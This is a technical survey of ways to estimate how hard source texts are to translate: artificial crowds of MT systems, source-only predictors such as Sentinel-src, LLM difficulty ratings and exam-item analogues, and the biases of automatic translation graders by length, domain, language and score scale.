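| Random numbers | 0.003 | 0.002 |

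On the ESA scores, the xCOMET crowd reached a DEC of 0.177. If there were no ties, it would have put 59 percent of text pairs in the same order as the human scores, compared with 50 percent by chance. Scoring the same translation that the raters scored raised the DEC only to 0.221. Using other systems' translations is therefore a smaller problem than the disagreement between xCOMET and the raters about the same translation. Some of that disagreement comes from noise in the human scores, and the rest comes from xCOMET.

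Proietti and colleagues treat the true crowd as an upper bound for the artificial one. The comparison is useful, but the bound is not strict, because an average over many systems can be less noisy than a single score. The average human score, for instance, had a higher DEC than either true crowd.

The oracle's 0.301 is also a generous limit, because each average includes the human score it is used to predict. Even if 13 translators' scores were unrelated to each other, their average would have a Pearson correlation of 1/√13 = 0.28 with each translator's scores, which for normally distributed scores is a tau of about 0.18. Leaving out the tested translator would give a fairer limit for predicting how a new system will do. That limit would very likely be below 0.301, so the artificial crowd is probably closer to the best possible result than the table suggests.

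A DEC of 0.177 is too low for decisions about single texts. If the crowd rates one text slightly harder than another, their order will often be reversed in the human scores. But a weak correlation can still help with large groups of texts. For normally distributed scores, a tau of 0.177 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.27, and the quarter of the texts that the crowd rates hardest would average about a third of a standard deviation below the mean human score.

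Raters' inconsistency lowers the DEC of every method, so the low value also doesn't show that the crowd is poor at predicting the quality that careful, repeated human scoring would find. If half of the variation in human scores were noise, a correlation of 0.27 with the actual scores would mean a correlation of 0.39 with noise-free ones. Estimating the real share of noise would require several ratings of the same translations.

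The evidence also covers a limited range of texts. According to *ComplexityMT* (2026), earlier research on difficulty for machine translation dealt mainly with single sentences and English source texts. Averaging the scores of several systems might measure difficulty better or worse for long documents or texts in other languages.

### The effect of length and scoring protocol

On the MQM scores, the xCOMET crowd had a lower DEC than a simple count of tokens (0.207 against 0.222), and the team's significance test also placed it lower. By language pair, the crowd did worse for English to German (0.243 against 0.262) and Japanese to Chinese (0.220 against 0.256), but slightly better for English to Spanish (0.159 against 0.147).

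The human scoring protocol explains much of this. MQM totals grow with length, so a token count directly predicts part of the score. The version of xCOMET used in the crowd has a fixed score range, so its scores cannot keep falling as a text gets longer. Under ESA, where human scores also have a fixed range, the crowd outperformed length by 0.056.

The crowd's scores nevertheless depend heavily on source length, with a Pearson correlation of −0.63 on the texts with ESA scores, compared with −0.22 for the average human scores. Length therefore accounts for about 40 percent of the variation in the crowd's scores but only about 5 percent in the human averages. Ranking texts by this crowd's scores will put more long texts among the hardest than ranking them by ESA scores would.

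A partial correlation gives a rough idea of what the crowd adds to length. It estimates how far two sets of scores still agree after removing what each shares with a third. For Kendall's tau, the formula is

(τ_ch − τ_cl × τ_hl)/√((1 − τ_cl²)(1 − τ_hl²)),

where c is the crowd's score, h the human score and l the length, with signs chosen so that longer texts count as harder. A Pearson correlation of 0.63 corresponds to a tau of about 0.43 for normal data. With this value for τ_cl, the partial correlation is about 0.14 for the ESA scores and 0.13 for the MQM scores, if the crowd depends on length to the same extent in both. The crowd thus seems to add nearly as much information under MQM as under ESA, even though it loses to length there.

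A researcher who wants to predict MQM totals could therefore combine the systems' average score with the token count. To find out which kinds of writing are hard to translate, they could rank texts by how far the average score falls below the usual score for texts of the same length.

### Whose difficulty the crowd measures

A ranking based on the average score of several systems depends on which systems are included. The table gives the tau-b for each pair in Proietti and colleagues' comparison of four systems and a human translator. Tower-70B and the IOL Research system are built for translation, while GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 are general-purpose LLMs.

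| | IOL Research | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 | Tower-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translator | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.109 |
| Tower-70B | 0.176 | 0.158 | 0.151 | – |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.178 | 0.221 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.202 | – | – | – |

GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 agreed most, and the team suggests this is because both are general-purpose models. System type can explain only part of the pattern, since the two translation systems agreed less with each other than IOL Research did with GPT-4. Still, a crowd like theirs, with three LLMs and one translation model, may mostly measure what is hard for LLMs. It also fits some LLMs better than others, since its correlation with human scores was similar for most of the WMT systems they checked but lower for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

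Weak agreement between individuals does not prevent a stable average. When Lalor and colleagues split their 1,000 people into two halves, the difficulties from the two halves had a correlation of about 0.99. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the correlation between the averages of two groups of size k as

kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between two individuals. Two groups of 500 would agree this closely even if ρ were only between 0.13 and 0.20. Two groups of four would have a correlation of only about 0.4 to 0.5. A different choice of four systems could therefore change a difficulty ranking considerably.

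A simple way to check this is to compare the average scores of two different groups of translation systems, using a different quality metric for each group. If xCOMET scores both groups, its errors on each text will affect both averages and make them agree more than they should.

Averaging over more systems and more people would not close the gap between what is difficult for machines and what is difficult for people. Lalor and colleagues averaged over 1,000 networks and 1,000 people, which removes nearly all individual quirks, and the two sets of difficulties still had a correlation of only 0.33 to 0.50. The gap is harder to measure for translation because the comparison includes only one human translation of each text, so some of the low agreement in the top row of the table could come from that translator's strengths and weaknesses.

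The top row also measures only the quality of the finished translation, so a pun that takes a professional an hour to translate well counts as easy. Other researchers have measured human difficulty by translation time or eye tracking, and the pun would count as hard by those measures. An agency that sets prices by effort needs a measure of this kind, and an artificial crowd is a doubtful substitute.

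The low correlation helps an agency that only wants to decide which texts to give to a person. Because the order of difficulty for systems differs so much from the order for human translators, a professional should do well on many of the texts that systems translate badly.

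## Predicting difficulty from the source text alone

Estimating difficulty from the source text avoids having to translate and grade every text. One can count words, train a model on human scores, or ask an LLM how hard the text looks.

*Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* tested all of these against the human scores from WMT 2024. The table gives each method's difficulty estimation correlation (DEC). Sentinel-src and PreCOMET are trained predictors.

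| Method | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-src-24 | 0.182 | 0.246 |
| Sentinel-src, original version | 0.175 | 0.235 |
| PreCOMET, difficulty | 0.153 | 0.169 |
| PreCOMET, diversity | 0.142 | 0.167 |
| Text length | 0.121 | 0.222 |
| Command A, with target language | 0.104 | 0.120 |
| GPT-4o, with target language | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Syntactic complexity | 0.080 | 0.170 |
| GPT-4o, source text only | 0.077 | 0.090 |
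| Command A, source text only | 0.072 | 0.114 |
| Word rarity | −0.040 | −0.052 |

### Asking an LLM how hard a text is

GPT-4o and Command A are prompted to rate how proficient a person must be to translate the text, on a scale from 0 to 120. The scale follows the levels language schools use, from A1 for beginners (0 to 20) to C2 for mastery (101 to 120). Before giving a number, the model must comment on the vocabulary, the grammar, the density of meaning and any specialised knowledge the text requires. A second version of the prompt also names the target language.

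Neither GPT-4o nor Command A predicted difficulty well. If there were no ties, GPT-4o's DEC of 0.080 would mean that it put 54 percent of text pairs in the right order, compared with 56 percent for counting tokens. Naming the target language raised Command A's DEC on the ESA scores from 0.072 to 0.104 but made almost no difference for GPT-4o.

Much of the ratings' limited success also comes from source length, with which they had a Pearson correlation of 0.61. Controlling for length with the partial correlation from the previous section reduces Command A's correlation to about 0.06 with the ESA scores and 0.03 with the MQM scores.

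LLMs now grade finished translations fairly well, but rating the difficulty of a source text is a different task. An LLM grading "3 March" as a translation of "3. Mai" only has to notice the mismatch. If it sees only the German sentence, it has to predict the mistake, and nothing about an ordinary date suggests one. An LLM's ranking among the graders at WMT therefore doesn't show how well it rates source texts.

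The prompt may be partly responsible, because it is about human language skills instead of the expected quality of a machine translation. Sentinel-src rates "City get a nice easy draw at home." as one of the hardest WMT 2024 texts. "City" is a football club, and "draw" refers to the choice of an opponent, not a tied match. But every word is elementary, so a model that rates texts by language level could rate the sentence as easy. It might work better to ask for the score that a current system's translation would get.

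GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Command A from early 2025. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test with 2026 models and human translation scores. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Translation with Thought*. They needed difficulty labels to teach a translation model when to reason at length, so they had LLMs label texts as easy, medium or hard based on sentence structure, vocabulary, grammatical differences between the two languages, and the background knowledge required. On 100 texts, GPT-4o's labels had a correlation of 0.86 with those of professional translators, compared with 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.77 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

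These correlations are far higher than the DEC values, but they measure agreement about how hard a text looks. The translators did not score any translations for this check, and professionals and an LLM may both rate a dense legal sentence as hard even if current systems translate it well.

Ye and colleagues also compared automatic scores for easy and hard texts. A small model without reasoning averaged 64.9 on easy texts and 61.7 on hard ones in the subject areas it was trained on. In other areas, it averaged 67.5 on easy texts and 59.1 on hard ones. However, its translations of the hard texts were about three times as long, at 36 to 40 tokens compared with 13, so length alone might have separated the two groups about as well.

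### LLM ratings of exam questions

Education researchers have a similar problem, because they want to know how hard a new exam question is before students answer it. Their results can show whether LLMs are bad at judging difficulty in general or only in translation.

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 LLMs to rate the difficulty of exam questions, which they supplied with the correct answers. The questions came from a US medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests, and the SAT, a US college admission test. Spearman's rank correlation between the ratings and difficulties based on real students' answers averaged 0.28 over all the models and exams. It was highest for SAT mathematics, at 0.41, and lowest for medicine, at 0.13.

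GPT-4o's correlation with the exam difficulties averaged 0.40. For normally distributed data, this corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.27, well above its DEC of 0.080. But the exam difficulties are much less noisy than the translation scores, because more than 300 students answered each medical question, whereas DEC is calculated by comparing estimates with scores for single translations. The gap therefore doesn't prove that GPT-4o is better at predicting difficulty for exam questions than for translation.

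GPT-5, the newest model, did worse than the older GPT-4.1, averaging 0.34 compared with 0.44. A 2026 model therefore won't necessarily rate source texts better than GPT-4o did.

Two other findings are relevant to rating source texts with LLMs. The models agreed more with each other than with the students, so averaging several models' ratings removes little of their error. They also underestimated difficulty and gave most questions similar ratings. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026), a study of Brazil's ENEM exam, warns that a low average error can hide a bad ranking. For example, if 60, 65 and 70 percent of students answer three questions correctly and a model predicts 70, 65 and 60, its average error is under 7 points but its ranking is reversed.

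Getting a model to answer questions may predict their difficulty better than asking it how hard they are. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had LLMs play a classroom of students of varying ability, then estimated the difficulty of mathematics questions from the answers. The estimates correlated with results from real American pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12 at up to 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 respectively. Models that were worse at mathematics gave better predictions.

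Li and colleagues had less success with a similar method. They calculated difficulty from which LLMs answered each question correctly, but the result matched the difficulty for students even less well than the ratings did. Strong models easily answered many questions that were hard for students, and telling them to act like weak students did little to change this. The mathematics study used weaker open models, which may explain part of the difference.

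A translation crowd avoids this mismatch when the aim is to find texts that are hard for machines. The user wants to predict the systems' own mistakes, so the systems don't have to imitate anyone.

### Length, syntax and rare words

Token count is a strong baseline for such a simple measure, especially for predicting MQM totals, which grow with length. Other predictors are of little use unless they outperform it.

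Syntactic complexity measures how deeply the parts of a sentence are nested. A parser links each word to the word it depends on. These links form a tree, and the longest chain gives its height. In "The dog barked", "the" depends on "dog" and "dog" on "barked", so the tree has three levels. A relative clause inside another relative clause adds more levels.

On average, tree height was a worse predictor than length. But for Japanese to Chinese, its DEC on the MQM scores was 0.278, higher than the 0.256 for length and close to the 0.291 for Sentinel-src-24. For English to Spanish, it was only 0.073. The Japanese result comes from 559 texts in one language pair, so it needs to be replicated, but anyone who works with Japanese could easily test this feature on their own data.

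Word rarity had a DEC slightly below zero, which seems odd because rare words ought to cause mistakes. The formula may be the reason. It averages how often a text's words occur in a large collection, and a few very common words dominate that average. "The" makes up about 5 percent of English text, so "The court overturned the ruling" has an average frequency of about 2 percent, while "Court overturns ruling" is close to zero. The second counts as far rarer although it uses nearly the same vocabulary. A one-word text such as "Washington" also counts as rare, yet Sentinel-src rates it among the easiest in the WMT data. Counting the words below some frequency threshold would be a better test of whether rare words make a text hard.

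### Predictors trained on human scores

Sentinel-src was originally built to identify tests of graders in which a grader can score well by guessing translation quality from the source text. It is designed like a trained QE model and built on the multilingual encoder XLM-RoBERTa, but its only input is the source text.

The model first learns to predict direct assessments, then MQM scores. On one consumer graphics card, the first stage takes about three hours and the second about one. Sentinel-src-24 adds newer training data, up to WMT 2023. Sentinel-src-25 also includes the 2024 scores, so it cannot be tested fairly on WMT 2024. Testing it on WMT 2025 would also be problematic, because the organisers used it to select difficult texts for that year.

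A text appears in the training data once for every human score of one of its translations. Suppose three translations scored 60, 80 and 100. If the model predicts p for the text, the sum of the squared errors is

(60 − p)² + (80 − p)² + (100 − p)² = 3(p − 80)² + 800.

This is smallest when p is 80, the average score. The model therefore learns to predict the average score of a group of systems without translating anything itself.

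Sentinel-src can match an artificial crowd, which had a DEC of 0.177 on the ESA scores and 0.207 on the MQM scores. The crowd method grades real translations, but from only four systems, and its automatic grader makes mistakes. Sentinel-src learns directly from human scores of many more systems, which helps explain its performance. Even grading the same translation that the raters scored adds surprisingly little. On the MQM scores, MetricX reached a DEC of 0.248 this way, which was not significantly different from Sentinel-src-24's 0.246.

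Length explains only part of this success. Sentinel-src-24 correlates with source length at 0.66, similar to the crowd. After the same adjustment for length, its partial correlation is about 0.14 on the ESA scores, about the same as the crowd's, and 0.17 on the MQM scores, slightly higher than the crowd's.

Proietti, Perrella and colleagues (2025) give two example scores on the page where they published Sentinel-src-25. The scores are not percentages, and higher ones mean easier texts. "Please sign the form." gets 0.56, and a sentence with the idiom "spilled the beans" gets −0.08. They also inspected 200 texts that the model had rated as easy or difficult, grouped by length so that long texts would not dominate. The difficult ones often had complex constructions, were incomplete sentences such as headlines, or contained indirect speech. The easy ones were mostly single words or simple sentences.

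The scores are better for ranking texts than for predicting how good the translations will be. A model trained with squared error keeps its predictions close to the average when the source text explains little of the variation in quality. For normally distributed data, a DEC of 0.182 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.28. If human scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a well-calibrated model's predictions would have a standard deviation of only about 4 points.

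Zouhar and colleagues built a source-only version of MetricX and applied it to texts that an LLM had written to make translation systems fail. Its average score was 94.5 for ordinary WMT texts and 90.5 for the hardest set, while Gemini's grades for the translations fell from 89.8 to 45.4. The fall in grades is somewhat exaggerated because the team had used those grades to help choose the texts, but a predicted score of about 90 still did not indicate that the translations would be that bad. The predictor was much better at ranking the eight sets of texts in the experiment than at predicting their grades. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.79 with Gemini's average grades.

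The rewriting experiment in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* is a harsher test because its software swaps words specifically to lower the Sentinel-src-25 score. One version lowered the average from 0.29 to 0.00, and the average xCOMET score of the translations fell from 0.93 to 0.82. Scores for Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest of the three systems, fell about as much as the others'. The predictor's score therefore reflects something that affects recent systems too, although people also rated the new texts as much less grammatical.

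In the same experiment, the Sentinel score could fall further without a matching fall in xCOMET. When an LLM replaced two words in each text to make it harder, the Sentinel score fell to 0.18 and xCOMET to 0.86. A version of the software restricted to whole words lowered the Sentinel score to 0.02, but xCOMET stayed at 0.86. Much of the extra fall seems to come from texts that Sentinel-src scores too low. Picking the few lowest-scoring texts from a very large collection also risks selecting such texts, though the risk is smaller.

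Sentinel-src also doesn't take the target language into account, and it was trained on scores of older systems' translations. Adding recent scores to the training data raised its DEC on the ESA data from 0.175 to 0.182, which suggests that retraining helps a little.

PreCOMET, from the text-selection study by Zouhar, Cui and Sachan, also uses only the source text. One version predicts difficulty as item response theory defines it, and another predicts how much the systems' translations will differ. Both had a lower DEC than Sentinel-src, which is unsurprising because neither is designed to predict the average human score, the quantity used in the test. On the MQM scores, both did worse than a token count.

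In 2022, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend had already defined the task of predicting a translation's quality before producing it, which they called PreQuEL. According to *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, they tested only two language pairs and the output of one translation system. They also used an evaluation designed for quality estimation, so their results cannot be compared with the DEC values above.

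### The "Hindsight" study

The WMT 2024 scores do not measure how much editing the translations would have needed. Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026), in *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation*, used data from a project in which two native French speakers produced a French version of 6,193 English segments from Wikipedia articles. For each segment, they chose one of nine machine translations and corrected it, sometimes borrowing from the others.

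Four of the nine translations came from older systems built only for translation: OPUS-MT, MADLAD-400 and two sizes of NLLB. Llama 4 Scout produced four more with different prompts and amounts of context, and DeepSeek-R1 produced the last. DeepSeek-R1 refused to translate 165 segments on sensitive topics, which left 6,028 for the analysis.

The researchers measured each translation's quality with two metrics, both using the corrected French text as the reference. Translation edit rate (TER) is the number of edits needed to turn the translation into the reference, per 100 reference words. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 12.4, and the other systems averaged between 26 and 33. The second metric, COMET, is trained to predict human scores.

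They then tested twelve predictors of difficulty, including five readability formulas, and calculated Kendall's tau separately for each translation system. The table shows the ranges for the main predictors. A positive value means that texts predicted to be harder tended to have worse translations.

| Predictor | Agreement with COMET | Agreement with TER |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-src, two early versions | 0.30 to 0.46 | 0.05 to 0.16 |
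| Length | 0.26 to 0.33 | Almost none |
| Syntactic tree height | 0.17 to 0.24 | Almost none |
| Surprisal of a small translation model | – | 0.14 to 0.16 for most systems |

Surprisal is higher when a translation model assigns lower probabilities to the words of a translation. Marmonier and colleagues calculated it for the smaller NLLB model's own output, so the method requires translating each text once, which takes little computation. Surprisal was the most consistent predictor of editing, and it was predictive for both Llama 4's translations and those of older systems.

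Sentinel-src, length and tree height were related to COMET scores for all nine translations, so the relationships held even when the translator was an LLM. But COMET is a doubtful standard for testing predictors of difficulty. Like Sentinel-src, it builds on XLM-RoBERTa, and the two probably learned from many of the same WMT scores. Suppose COMET gives a 40-word translation a slightly lower score than an equally good 10-word one, because long texts usually scored lower in its training data. Sentinel-src has probably learned the same bias, so it would rate the longer text as harder and appear to be right, even though that text was translated just as well.

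Marmonier and colleagues suspect that shared training and a length effect of this kind explain part of the high correlations. A tau of 0.46 with COMET is therefore much weaker evidence than a comparison with the DEC of 0.182 for human scores would suggest. When they replaced COMET with chrF, which only compares character sequences, the pattern resembled the one for TER.

TER has its own weaknesses. It divides the number of edits by the length of the text, so long and short texts with the same density of errors get the same score, and length should predict TER poorly. It counts replacing a word with a synonym as heavily as correcting a wrong name. The translation that the editors chose to correct will also usually need fewer edits than an equally good alternative, which adds noise when ranking texts for one system. The low values for TER may therefore understate how well Sentinel-src predicts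 quality as a reader would judge it.

The study's most direct comparison of older systems with LLMs uses QE models, which score the finished translations. COMETKiwi's average tau with COMET was 0.49 for the older systems and 0.43 for the LLMs. MetricX's average tau with TER was 0.20 and 0.15, respectively. Individual systems differed more, with COMETKiwi reaching 0.53 for OPUS-MT and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. A QE model may therefore predict difficulty less well from a crowd of strong LLMs than from a crowd of older systems.

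The editors could see COMETKiwi's scores while they worked, but often chose a different translation from the one it scored highest. DeepSeek-R1 came fifth in COMETKiwi's average ranking, but was clearly the best by both TER and COMET. The researchers think COMETKiwi lacked the factual information needed to identify correct terms in encyclopedia articles. A source-only predictor avoids this mistake because it doesn't use the translation, though its estimate of how hard the terms are may still be wrong.

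They also checked whether LLMs translate segments worse towards the end of a long document, which would make late segments look hard even if their text was no harder to translate. They correlated each segment's position with its translation quality, then repeated the calculation after subtracting the average score of the sentence-by-sentence systems to allow for differences in difficulty. The effect was statistically significant, but tau never exceeded 0.05 in absolute value, so a difficulty ranking for encyclopedia articles translated into French needs no correction for position.

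## Grader errors that look like difficulty

A text can rank as hard because systems translate it badly, or because the grader underrates good translations of it. If a grader takes 8 points off anything written in slang, averaging over more systems does not remove the error, because every score contains it.

Grading translations of known quality can reveal grader errors that look like difficulty. If flawless professional translations of slang score 8 points below flawless translations of news, the difference comes from the grader. Many of the experiments below use some version of this test.

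### Length

Long texts give a system more chances to make a serious mistake, so some of their low scores are justified. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether graders also lower scores for length itself. They used documents that professionals had translated from English into ten languages and then revised. They had the graders score the first segment of each document (one or two sentences), then the first two segments together, and so on up to five. They treated the translations as free of errors, so the scores should have stayed level as the text grew.

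The scores fell for all six graders in all ten languages. The table shows the fall on a scale from 0 to 100, where a minor MQM error lowers the score by 4 points. The four LLM graders marked errors.

| Grader | Fall from one segment to five, by language |
|---|---|
| COMETKiwi | 1.5 to 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.0, fine-tuned for the task | 1.7 to 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.8 to 8.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5 to 9.3 |
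| MetricX-24, without references | 4.0 to 8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.4 to 13.5 |

A few overlooked mistakes in the professional translations could explain a small fall in score, but hardly one of 13.5 points. A 6-point fall would make a perfectly translated five-segment text rank as harder than a one-segment text with a minor error.

The bias seems to affect well-translated texts most. When the team put a major error into the first segment, MetricX's score changed less as they added correct text. Long texts that systems translate well therefore move towards the hard end of the ranking, while badly translated ones move less.

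Zhang and colleagues trace MetricX's bias to its training data, in which long translations without errors are rare, so the model learned to associate length with errors. Larger versions of MetricX, trained on the same data, were no less biased when comparing a shorter translation with a longer one. Changing the training target helped more. The team trained a version to predict errors per unit of length, then multiplied its prediction by the length so that real errors still add up as they do in MQM. Its scores fell less steeply on passages of more than three segments, and its results on standard WMT tests stayed within 1.5 points of the original's. Giving MetricX a reference translation also weakened the bias but did not remove it.

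Someone with a ready-made grader can measure its length bias by grading error-free translations of several lengths and fitting a line to the scores. If the line falls by 1.5 points per segment, length alone lowers the score of a five-segment text by 4 × 1.5 = 6 points relative to a one-segment text. A five-segment text that scores 80 is therefore as hard as a one-segment text that scores 86. The translations need to be error-free because correcting scores with a line fitted to machine translations would also remove the real difficulty of long texts.

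The wordiness of a translation has a smaller and less consistent effect. Zhang and colleagues also graded 1,759 pairs of translations, one shorter and one longer, that two bilingual annotators had judged equally good. MetricX-24 favoured the shorter one in 56.4 percent of the pairs translated from English and 51.9 percent of those translated into English. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the longer one in 58 to 59 percent, and the Llama and Qwen judges showed almost no preference. The effect matters more for comparisons between concise and wordy systems than for comparisons between texts.

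Very long documents may instead look easier to translate than they are. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which LLM judges marked fewer errors as the input grew.

### Unfamiliar kinds of text

A trained grader learns from the kinds of text that people have scored, and may misjudge others, such as speech transcripts. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warn that graders probably cannot handle speech-recognition errors in the source text. Suppose a speaker says "We had to brake on the ice" and the software writes "break". A system that works out the right word will translate it correctly, but a grader that compares the translation with the transcript will mark it as a mistranslation, and the low score will make the text look difficult.

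Graders can also overrate translations of speech. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026, *In the Blind*) needed substitutes for human references at WMT 2026, so they had seven models translate 3,277 documents and used software to choose one translation of each, mainly by its MetricX-24 score. WMT's raters later scored a sample of the chosen translations, judging speech against the original video. Those by leading general-purpose LLMs scored within two ESA points of the strongest systems, but those by open models specialised in translation scored 14 to 17 points below the strongest systems, and 24 points below on speech. Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations scored almost the same on both groups of documents (82.8 and 82.5), so the gap was not simply due to harder documents. The software had chosen bad translations because MetricX-24 overrated them, and the worst were translations of speech.

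Comparing average scores between domains can also mislead. The next table shows the average MetricX penalty for the chosen translations, where higher is worse.

| Domain | MetricX penalty |
|---|---|
| Speech | 1.99 |
| Software | 2.59 |
| Education | 4.35 |
| Fact-checking | 5.29 |
| Social media | 8.13 |
| News | 8.81 |

News has more than four times the penalty of speech in these figures, but much of the difference probably comes from the length of the graded units. The team graded news by the paragraph, speech by the utterance and software by the interface element, and short units get small penalties. Human scores from WMT 2025 also suggest that speech is hard to translate, at least for the best English-to-Estonian system, which did far worse on speech than on literary texts. Comparisons between domains should use units of similar length.

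To detect a bias against a domain, researchers can have people score a sample of translations from each domain, then compare the average gap between human and automatic scores across domains. If the gap has a standard deviation of 15 points across translations, 100 translations per domain give each average a standard error of 1.5 points, which is small enough to detect an 8-point bias. Researchers can then use each domain's average gap to correct its automatic scores, as long as the same raters scored every domain.

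WMT also asks researchers each year to build "challenge sets" of translations that graders misjudge. Its listed examples include *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*. A challenge set from the project's domain lets a project team compare graders before paying for its own human scores.

### Low-resource languages

A grader is less accurate in languages that were scarce in its training data, because its encoder was trained on little text in them and people have scored few translations. Li, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating WMT 2025 Metrics Shared Task Submissions*, measured this effect with 12,768 human scores for translations from English, French and Portuguese into 11 African languages. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the graders' scores and the human scores, averaged over the languages.

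| Grader | Uses a reference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SSA-COMET-MTL | Yes | 0.630 |
| AfriCOMET-1.1-MTL | Yes | 0.552 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.506 |
| MetricX-25-QE | No | 0.427 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.363 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | No | 0.244 |

The average over graders varied widely between languages, at 0.491 for Portuguese to Nyanja and 0.147 for Portuguese to Emakhuwa. Even these values may overstate how well the graders' scores rank difficulty, because they pool translations from strong and weak systems.

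If a grader can barely read the target language, its scores depend mostly on the source text and on superficial features of the translation, such as its length. A ranking for Emakhuwa would then be mostly noise, plus whatever the grader has learned about hard source texts in other languages. Including such a language in a cross-language average adds that noise to every text's score.

Better training data reduces the problem. AfriCOMET has the same architecture as COMET-22, but its encoder was trained on much more text in African languages. SSA-COMET-MTL was also trained on scored translations from the same collection as the test data, which raised the correlation from 0.552 to 0.630. The gain might be smaller on texts other than news.

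Both models use references, which most difficulty rankings lack. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) found COMETKiwi poorly calibrated for underrepresented languages and averaged its score with that of LaBSE, which measures how similar in meaning two sentences in different languages are. The two scores correlated at only 0.528 on 5,060 translations into four languages, so they probably make partly different mistakes. On candidate translations of known quality, the average separated good from bad better than either score alone for Arabic and Belarusian.

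The WMT 2025 organisers were more cautious with Bhojpuri and Maasai. They dropped the trained graders and LLM judges from the preliminary ranking because they had no evidence that these worked for the two languages. They had good references, so they used only chrF++, a crude string-matching metric that doesn't depend on a model's knowledge of the language.

### Score scales that differ between languages

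A grader that ranks translations well within each language may still give equally good translations different scores in different languages. This is hard to prove with human scores, because raters also differ between languages. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *XQ-MEval* by constructing translations of equal quality. They started with 102 English sentences and their professional translations into nine languages. GPT-4o inserted single major errors, such as an omission or a phrase left in English, and native speakers rejected unsuitable ones. The team then combined up to five errors in one translation. Translations with the same number of errors have the same MQM penalty in every language.

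The table shows average scores for three of the nine languages, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Grader | Major errors | Chinese | Japanese | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET-XL | 1 | 82.9 | 81.1 | 91.5 |
| xCOMET-XL | 3 | 56.1 | 48.8 | 73.6 |
| xCOMET-XL | 5 | 37.4 | 32.5 | 55.4 |
| COMETKiwi-23 | 1 | 66.3 | 67.7 | 60.9 |
| COMETKiwi-23 | 3 | 47.0 | 49.4 | 39.0 |
| COMETKiwi-23 | 5 | 33.8 | 39.5 | 24.8 |

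German appears easiest of the three languages by xCOMET and hardest by COMETKiwi-23, even though the translations were constructed to be equal in quality. A fixed cut-off is equally misleading, because sending every translation with an xCOMET score below 70 to a human editor would catch the Chinese and Japanese translations with three major errors but miss the German ones.

A constant score difference between languages does not affect the ranking of texts if every text is translated into every language. But scores also fall at different rates as errors increase. Under xCOMET, going from one error to three lowers the score by 32 points in Japanese and 18 in German. Suppose one text has three errors in Japanese and one in German, and a second has the reverse. The first averages (48.8 + 91.5)/2 = 70.2 and the second (81.1 + 73.6)/2 = 77.4, so the first looks harder even though both have four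 errors.

The remedy in *XQ-MEval* is to standardise the scores within each language:

z = (score − μ)/σ.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the grader's scores for the constructed translations in that language, which contain zero to five errors. On single translations in nine languages, this adjustment raised xCOMET's Kendall correlation with the true number of errors from 0.44 to 0.49, and COMETKiwi-23's from 0.38 to 0.40. In a small test on real translations into German and Spanish, COMETKiwi-23's correlation with the human ranking of systems rose from 0.45 to 0.47. These gains are modest, and errors inserted by an LLM may affect graders differently from a translation system's own mistakes.

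The mean has to come from translations of equal quality. If a project standardised the scores of ordinary machine translations instead, Maasai and Ukrainian would both average zero, and the scores would no longer show the real difference in difficulty between them. This is harmless when ranking source texts, but not when deciding which languages need human translators.

The choice of grader may matter more than the correction. COMETKiwi-22's scales were fairly even across languages, with a standard deviation between languages of 2 to 4 percent of the mean score. For its successor, COMETKiwi-23, the standard deviation was 6 percent of the mean for translations with one error and 19 percent for those with five, so a newer version is not always more even.

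### Near-perfect translations

Good translations contain few errors for a grader to measure. Kanojia and colleagues selected the translation that human raters had scored highest for each of 1,409 WMT 2025 paragraphs in seven language pairs. These translations had an average ESA score of 94.2. Among them, the correlation with the human scores was 0.495 for MetricX-24, 0.166 for xCOMET and 0.071 for COMETKiwi.

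Some of this weakness comes from the design of the test. Correlations fall when all the translations are good, and choosing the highest of several noisy human scores favours translations that happened to be scored leniently. MetricX's lead may come partly from differences between languages, since it gave its worst average scores to Estonian and Icelandic, the two languages with the lowest human scores. It may be less reliable within one language than 0.495 suggests.

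xCOMET also finds errors where people see almost none. On WMT 2025 translations, it marked 6.77 errors per paragraph, compared with 0.72 for a human annotator, and often called an error major or critical when the annotator had called it minor. In Chinese and Japanese, it marked about 40 times as many. Its average score for the best Czech-to-German translations was 0.446 out of 1, though raters gave them 98.7 out of 100.

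False marks of this kind turn the easy end of a difficulty ranking into noise. A text with a flawless translation may rank in the middle because the grader objected to an unusual but correct phrase. LLM judges also struggle with close calls. In the FiRE experiments, Gao and colleagues tested seven LLM judges on pairs of English-to-Chinese translations that three annotators had also judged. On faithfulness, the LLM judges matched the annotators an average of 57.6 percent of the time when all three annotators had agreed, but only 43.4 percent when two had.

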